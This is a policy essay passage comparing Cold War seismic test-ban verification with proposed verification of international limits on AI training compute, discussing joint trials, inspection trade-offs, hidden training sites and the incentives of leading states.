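6. Each team seals its estimates before anyone reveals the true sizes. It can do this by adding a long random string to each estimate and handing over the hash. Without the random string, a rival could hash every plausible number until one matched. Sykes and Ekstrom's estimate of the 1988 Soviet explosion was convincing because they used formulas they already had.
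7. Both sides publish the true sizes, the estimates and the recordings. The United States kept the official 1988 yields secret, which prevented independent seismologists from using them for calibration.

Suppose one team produced these invented results:

| True size (10^20 operations) | Estimate (10^20 operations) | Estimate divided by true size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
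| 5 | 7.0 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 27 | 1.35 |

Every estimate is too high, on average by a factor of about 1.29. Dividing all five by 1.29 brings them within 9 per cent of the true sizes. The team's estimates therefore have a large systematic error and a small random one, like the estimates analysts made when they used the Nevada formula for Soviet tests. But the team fitted the correction to these same jobs, so the two sides would have to test it, unchanged, on a second set of sealed jobs.

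The trial would also need many honest jobs to measure false alarms. A monitor that raised none in 100 honest jobs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent, because a monitor with that rate would raise none in 100 such jobs about 5 per cent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

To measure how much the sensors leak, the host could run 50 jobs, each using one of ten public model designs, without saying which. A separate team from the other country would try to identify the design used in each job from the recordings. Random guessing would get about five right. If the team got 20 right, the sensors would be revealing more than the amount of work, and companies would have good reason to keep them away from private models. The rules of the 1988 experiment guarded against the same kind of leak.

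Private scientists could start such a trial, as the NRDC did in Kazakhstan, perhaps with equipment from the existing American pilots. They would still need each government's permission to attach foreign sensors to computers on its territory.

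## Where the comparison with seismology holds and where it fails

Supporters of AI verification often cite seismology as a precedent, but the four seismic projects had very different results. Amodo names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models, and Tim Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that seismic monitoring was a technology that made an agreement possible.

| | Geneva expert talks, 1958–59 | Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | NRDC and Soviet Academy, 1986–88 | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 |
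|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official standing | Delegations under government instruction | Standing group of the disarmament conference | Private American group and Soviet Academy | Agreement between the two governments |
| Data available | One underground nuclear test in 1958, several by 1959 | Mostly earthquakes and quarry blasts, recorded in dozens of countries | Noise, earthquakes and three chemical explosions, but no Soviet nuclear tests | Two nuclear tests, plus the yields of five past tests from each side |
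| Reciprocity | Low: no joint measurements | High: participants exchanged data, though the United States paid most | Partial: stations in both countries, on unequal terms | High: each side measured a test at the other's site |
| Time taken | Seven weeks in 1958, a few more in 1959 | 20 years | Six weeks to the first station, 15 months to the chemical explosions | Nine months from decision to second test |
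| Technical result | A design for about 170 posts, then two rival formulas | A working prototype of the network and data centre | Evidence that stations near the Soviet site could detect very small explosions | On-site results within about 6% of each other at Semipalatinsk |
| Political result | Opened treaty talks, then added to the deadlock | Basis of the test ban's seismic network | Data for supporters of a test halt in Congress | Helped bring about new protocols and ratification of the Threshold Test Ban |

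### What the successful projects shared

The Group of Scientific Experts and the Joint Verification Experiment had the clearest results. In both, scientists from rival states recorded the same events under procedures they had agreed on beforehand. The Geneva delegations of 1959 had no joint measurements to work from. The NRDC's team took measurements with Soviet colleagues, but it had to switch off its stations during the explosions that mattered most.

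The two successful projects also had narrow tasks, and nobody asked the scientists whether a test ban was a good idea. According to Lab-to-Lab, the governments designed the 1988 experiment to compare ways of measuring an explosion, so they could agree on a verification protocol and ratify the treaty.

Starting early also helped. According to an unpublished account of how the NRDC project began, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, negotiators had usually left verification until last, and Thomas Cochran wanted the technology ready by the time they were finishing a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts achieved this for the Comprehensive Test Ban.

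Politics may explain much of this success, since both projects made most of their progress after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. We cannot tell from four cases how well the same methods would have worked with a less willing Soviet government. Joint measurement does seem to have made results last longer. The 1958 design lost American support within months, once new data came in, while later studies of Soviet yields did not overturn the 1988 findings.

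### What a rival can observe from outside

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies play a leading role, and that the technology changes fast. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies not to copy.

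The first big difference from seismology is that the content of a computation stays inside the building, even though the computation uses power and gives off heat. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that the testing country can weaken but cannot keep within its borders.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show how much outside observation can matter. In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately decided they did not want them either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments signed the SALT I agreement without inspections.

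Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model. This is probably the most serious technical difference from seismology, because a verifier needs the other state's permission for almost everything beyond locating buildings. Still, seismologists also needed Soviet cooperation to calibrate their yield estimates. The Lop Nor dispute also shows that they can detect a signal from another country without being able to tell what caused it.

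Governments can at least protect each other's ability to monitor what is visible. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows a rule from the 1972 treaty on missile defence that neither side may interfere with the satellites and other national means the other uses for verification.

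### A limit that loses its meaning

A kiloton is the same amount of energy today as it was in 1963. An arithmetic operation is also a fixed unit, but developers keep finding ways to get more capable models out of the same number of operations.

Better training methods make small hidden sites more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. Three years after a treaty set a limit of 10^25 operations, a developer could reach the same ability with 1.25 × 10^24. To keep that ability out of reach, the governments would have to lower the limit to the new figure. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would reach the new limit in 36 days, compared with 9½ months for the old one.

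Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, raises the further problem that developers can give a finished model more compute to reason with when it answers, so new abilities can appear without a new training run. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is complete. He does not expect training compute to remain a good measure forever.

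This problem would weaken an agreement over several years but wouldn't prevent a first one. Governments could lower the limit on a schedule. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, but this would be harder to check because research leaves fewer physical traces than training. Test bans have a milder version of the problem, since weapon designers can now use computer simulations to learn some of what they once learned from explosions.

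### What inspectors would learn

A seismometer records tremors and reveals little else, but monitoring equipment in a data centre might reveal how a company designs its models or which facilities do secret government work. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exposure is the main reason arms control is so rare.

In their mathematical model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. An agreement without inspections holds only if the first state expects to lose at least as much from cheating as it expects to gain:

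δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the surplus, the total benefit to both sides of avoiding an arms race or war. G is what a cheater gains if its secret programme succeeds, compared with what it would get if the agreement broke down. In each period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because both sides value the future less than the present. The left side of the formula is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation.

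Inspections raise τ, but they may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a conflict. Conflict then becomes more attractive to that state and less wasteful overall, which reduces S, so less is available to reward compliance. The table uses invented numbers, with δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and k = 0.05.

| Monitoring | τ | S | G | Penalty | Temptation | Agreement holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
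| No inspections | 0.50 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | No |
| Inspections that reveal only cheating | 0.95 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Inspections that also reveal weaknesses | 0.95 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0.34 | 0.41 | No |

In the last row the agreement fails even though inspectors would detect 95 per cent of unfinished attempts. Perfect detection would raise the penalty only to 0.36, which is still too low. (Agreements with inspections must also meet a second condition, that the inspected state would not do better by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The table assumes that it would not.)

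The history of test bans fits this account. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman quote, Soviet officials believed compulsory inspections would collect information irrelevant to verification, "in short, espionage". Yet in 1959 they accepted inspections in Antarctica, which exposed nothing on Soviet territory, so they did not object to inspections on principle.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows that a refusal to admit inspectors can be misleading. Saddam Hussein's government mostly obstructed inspectors at his palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Many American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. A government that closes a data centre to inspectors might likewise be protecting military work that the agreement allows.

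In negotiations for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they could not accept them in their own factories. They settled for continuous access to one missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Designers of power sensors and network taps for data centres are trying to build similar devices, but nobody has shown that such a device can keep a company's secrets from a determined state.

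### Civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies to find out which of them states manage to control. They asked how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

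| | Few uses | Uses throughout the army and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range ballistic missiles: best prospects for control | Warships and aircraft: agreements with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

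Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would need to see the inner workings of AI systems to identify the military ones, and states would refuse because access to the same software could reveal much else. They suggest rules on how states behave instead of limits on what they possess, but a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

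Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against a ban on military AI. A limit on all large training runs would not require anyone to separate military models from commercial ones. They mention that the great powers had a similar option between the world wars, when they could have limited tanks by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. That ban would have been easy to monitor but very expensive for the civilian economy. A limit on training would be less drastic, but companies would still lose legitimate civilian uses along with the dangerous ones.

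The verifier would still have to tell training from inference, and the chips would still be in buildings that hold many other secrets. Engineers can help with the first problem by linking groups of chips to one another only through slow connections, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, so that a data centre for inference would be physically different from one for training. AI would then be more like warships and aircraft, for which states have reached limited agreements.

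### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them. He argues that improving the monitoring could make such an agreement less likely:

1. A government fears that a rival will learn too much from the monitoring data, so it restricts what it hands over.
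2. The missing data leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt and demand stricter checks. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's view that adequate verification is a political settlement.
4. Stricter checks need more access, which increases the original fear.

AI makes this worse because software that finds a hidden training run in the data can also find other sensitive information. A series of simple reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival can also store the data and analyse them years later with better software, so a cautious government has to assume that the rival will eventually find any secrets they contain.

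The history of seismic monitoring supports part of this argument. The Reagan administration demanded more certainty even though measurements had improved. But in the early 1960s the United States asked for fewer inspections as it lowered its estimates of how many earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Better monitoring probably narrows the room for agreement only when it reveals other secrets faster than it removes doubt about cheating. Seismic monitoring rarely did this, but AI monitoring could.

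Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let the monitored state check exactly what a device collects, keeps and passes on, and to have testers measure how much a rival could infer from repeated readings. He cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers this unproven for a whole agreement when the adversary is a state. He also wants independent teams to attack the monitoring system under rules agreed in advance, so that opponents of the agreement cannot present every imaginable trick as proof that it is worthless.

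### Scientists and companies

Seismologists had a civilian reason to work together because they already studied earthquakes, which also gave the Group of Scientific Experts daily events to practise on without putting secrets at risk. AI verification has no similar tradition of civilian work. Baker and colleagues explain that ordinary computer security usually relies on trusting someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider. A treaty verifier has to assume that all of them may be working together under government orders. As of early 2025, most of the problems this creates had received little or no research.

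More money could reduce this gap. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one type of verification hardware, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for such devices in 2025. In 1959, when a dollar bought far more, the Berkner panel wanted more than that for seismology every year. Power measurements on public models could also help AI researchers as earthquakes helped seismologists, because anyone with a suitable chip can repeat the measurements.

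Governments owned the bombs they tested, but companies own the AI chips, so an AI agreement would open private buildings to foreigners. This is another common objection, but governments have imposed inspections on private industry before, and nuclear inspectors already visit commercial plants. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors for industrial espionage, yet West Germany still helped negotiate the inspection rules. The agency reported in 1998 that nobody had substantiated any leak of its confidential inspection data since 1970. However, it was judging its own record, and a nuclear power plant probably holds fewer valuable secrets than a leading AI laboratory.

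### Copies and late detection

A state that carries out a secret nuclear test still has to build its weapons, so even late detection gives its rivals time to respond. A trained model is ready to use and easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another site in under half an hour. Daley writes that detection after copying "provides information, not a warning". According to Hatz, other researchers have noted that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

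This means a higher λ in Coe and Vaynman's formula. They assume the cheater makes only modest progress in each period, so the other side has time to react. But 10,000 chips can complete a prohibited run in about a month. If an inspection takes two months to arrange, a state could finish the run and copy the model before inspectors arrived.

The best way to avoid late detection at declared data centres is to monitor training while it happens. In the trials on single chips, power sensors typically detected hidden training within seconds. Daley would add rapid procedures for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections. These measures don't help with sites that nobody has found, so late detection matters most there.

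A verification method for AI might also be out of date by the time both sides trust it. The Group of Scientific Experts took twenty years, and Scher and Thiergart warn that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. But the joint experiment of 1988 took only nine months, and much of the twenty years passed while governments did not want a treaty. Daley therefore recommends short cycles of joint testing that scientists can revise as they go.

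### The case for concentrating on chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the most hopeful comparison. Mauricio Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, would verify only the most compute-intensive AI development, using mechanisms built into the chips, such as secure activity logs, because algorithms and data are much harder to track.

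Baker argues that most of the remaining difficulties would be ones that nuclear negotiators have already overcome. States may not want to say where their data centres are, but nearly all have told the International Atomic Energy Agency where their nuclear power facilities are, and the superpowers gave each other the locations of missile bases. States may also not want inspectors near secret technology, but under the New START treaty inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their shape.

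The argument depends on two preparations, which Baker calls "tall orders". Engineers have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips run. Governments also have to set up a limited system that they can easily strengthen later, as they did with nuclear inspections.

The nuclear record shows why the second preparation matters. Under the standard safeguards agreements, inspectors checked declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. After the discovery in 1991, governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wider powers, and Baker finds no known major failure since then in states that accepted them. But few states have tested the stronger system. It is also slow, and for 2021 the agency had not finished checking for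 undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states where both the standard agreement and the agreement granting wider powers were in force.

Baker makes a good case that secrecy and cost need not rule out a first agreement. But the plan to start small and improve is riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons. The world discovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before it had produced a bomb, but a state that exploited a similar gap in an AI agreement might already have its model by the time it was caught.

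### A side that expects to stay ahead

Even perfect instruments would not help if a government thought it had more to gain from winning the AI race than from an agreement. Daley's proposed agreement relies on both sides wanting to avoid surprises. If a lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, he writes, the side that was behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no incentive to take part.

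Coe and Vaynman's formula leads to the same conclusion. With the numbers in the second row of the earlier table and perfect detection, the penalty for cheating is 0.45. The temptation to cheat exceeds this penalty if G, the gain from success, rises above about 5.6. G was 5.0 in the table, so a modest increase in what a government expected to win would rule out an agreement.

Some critics think this is normal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the idea that "opponents with hostile designs" would limit capabilities they consider critical. It adds that the US government tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement.

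But a country that leads in AI may still want limits that favour it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. Maurer finds that governments often pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defence. For instance, the United States might accept a limit on AI training that preserved its lead.

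China would then have little reason to sign. Hatz describes research on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to the same research, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

An AI agreement is therefore most likely when neither government is confident of a lasting lead. The eight-month lead that American testers estimated in April 2026 is short if progress is steady, but it could be decisive if AI systems soon speed up their own development. The two governments cannot learn which is true from joint research on sensors.

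Their expectations can change for other reasons. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. The Soviet Union opened up to seismic monitoring soon after Gorbachev became its leader.
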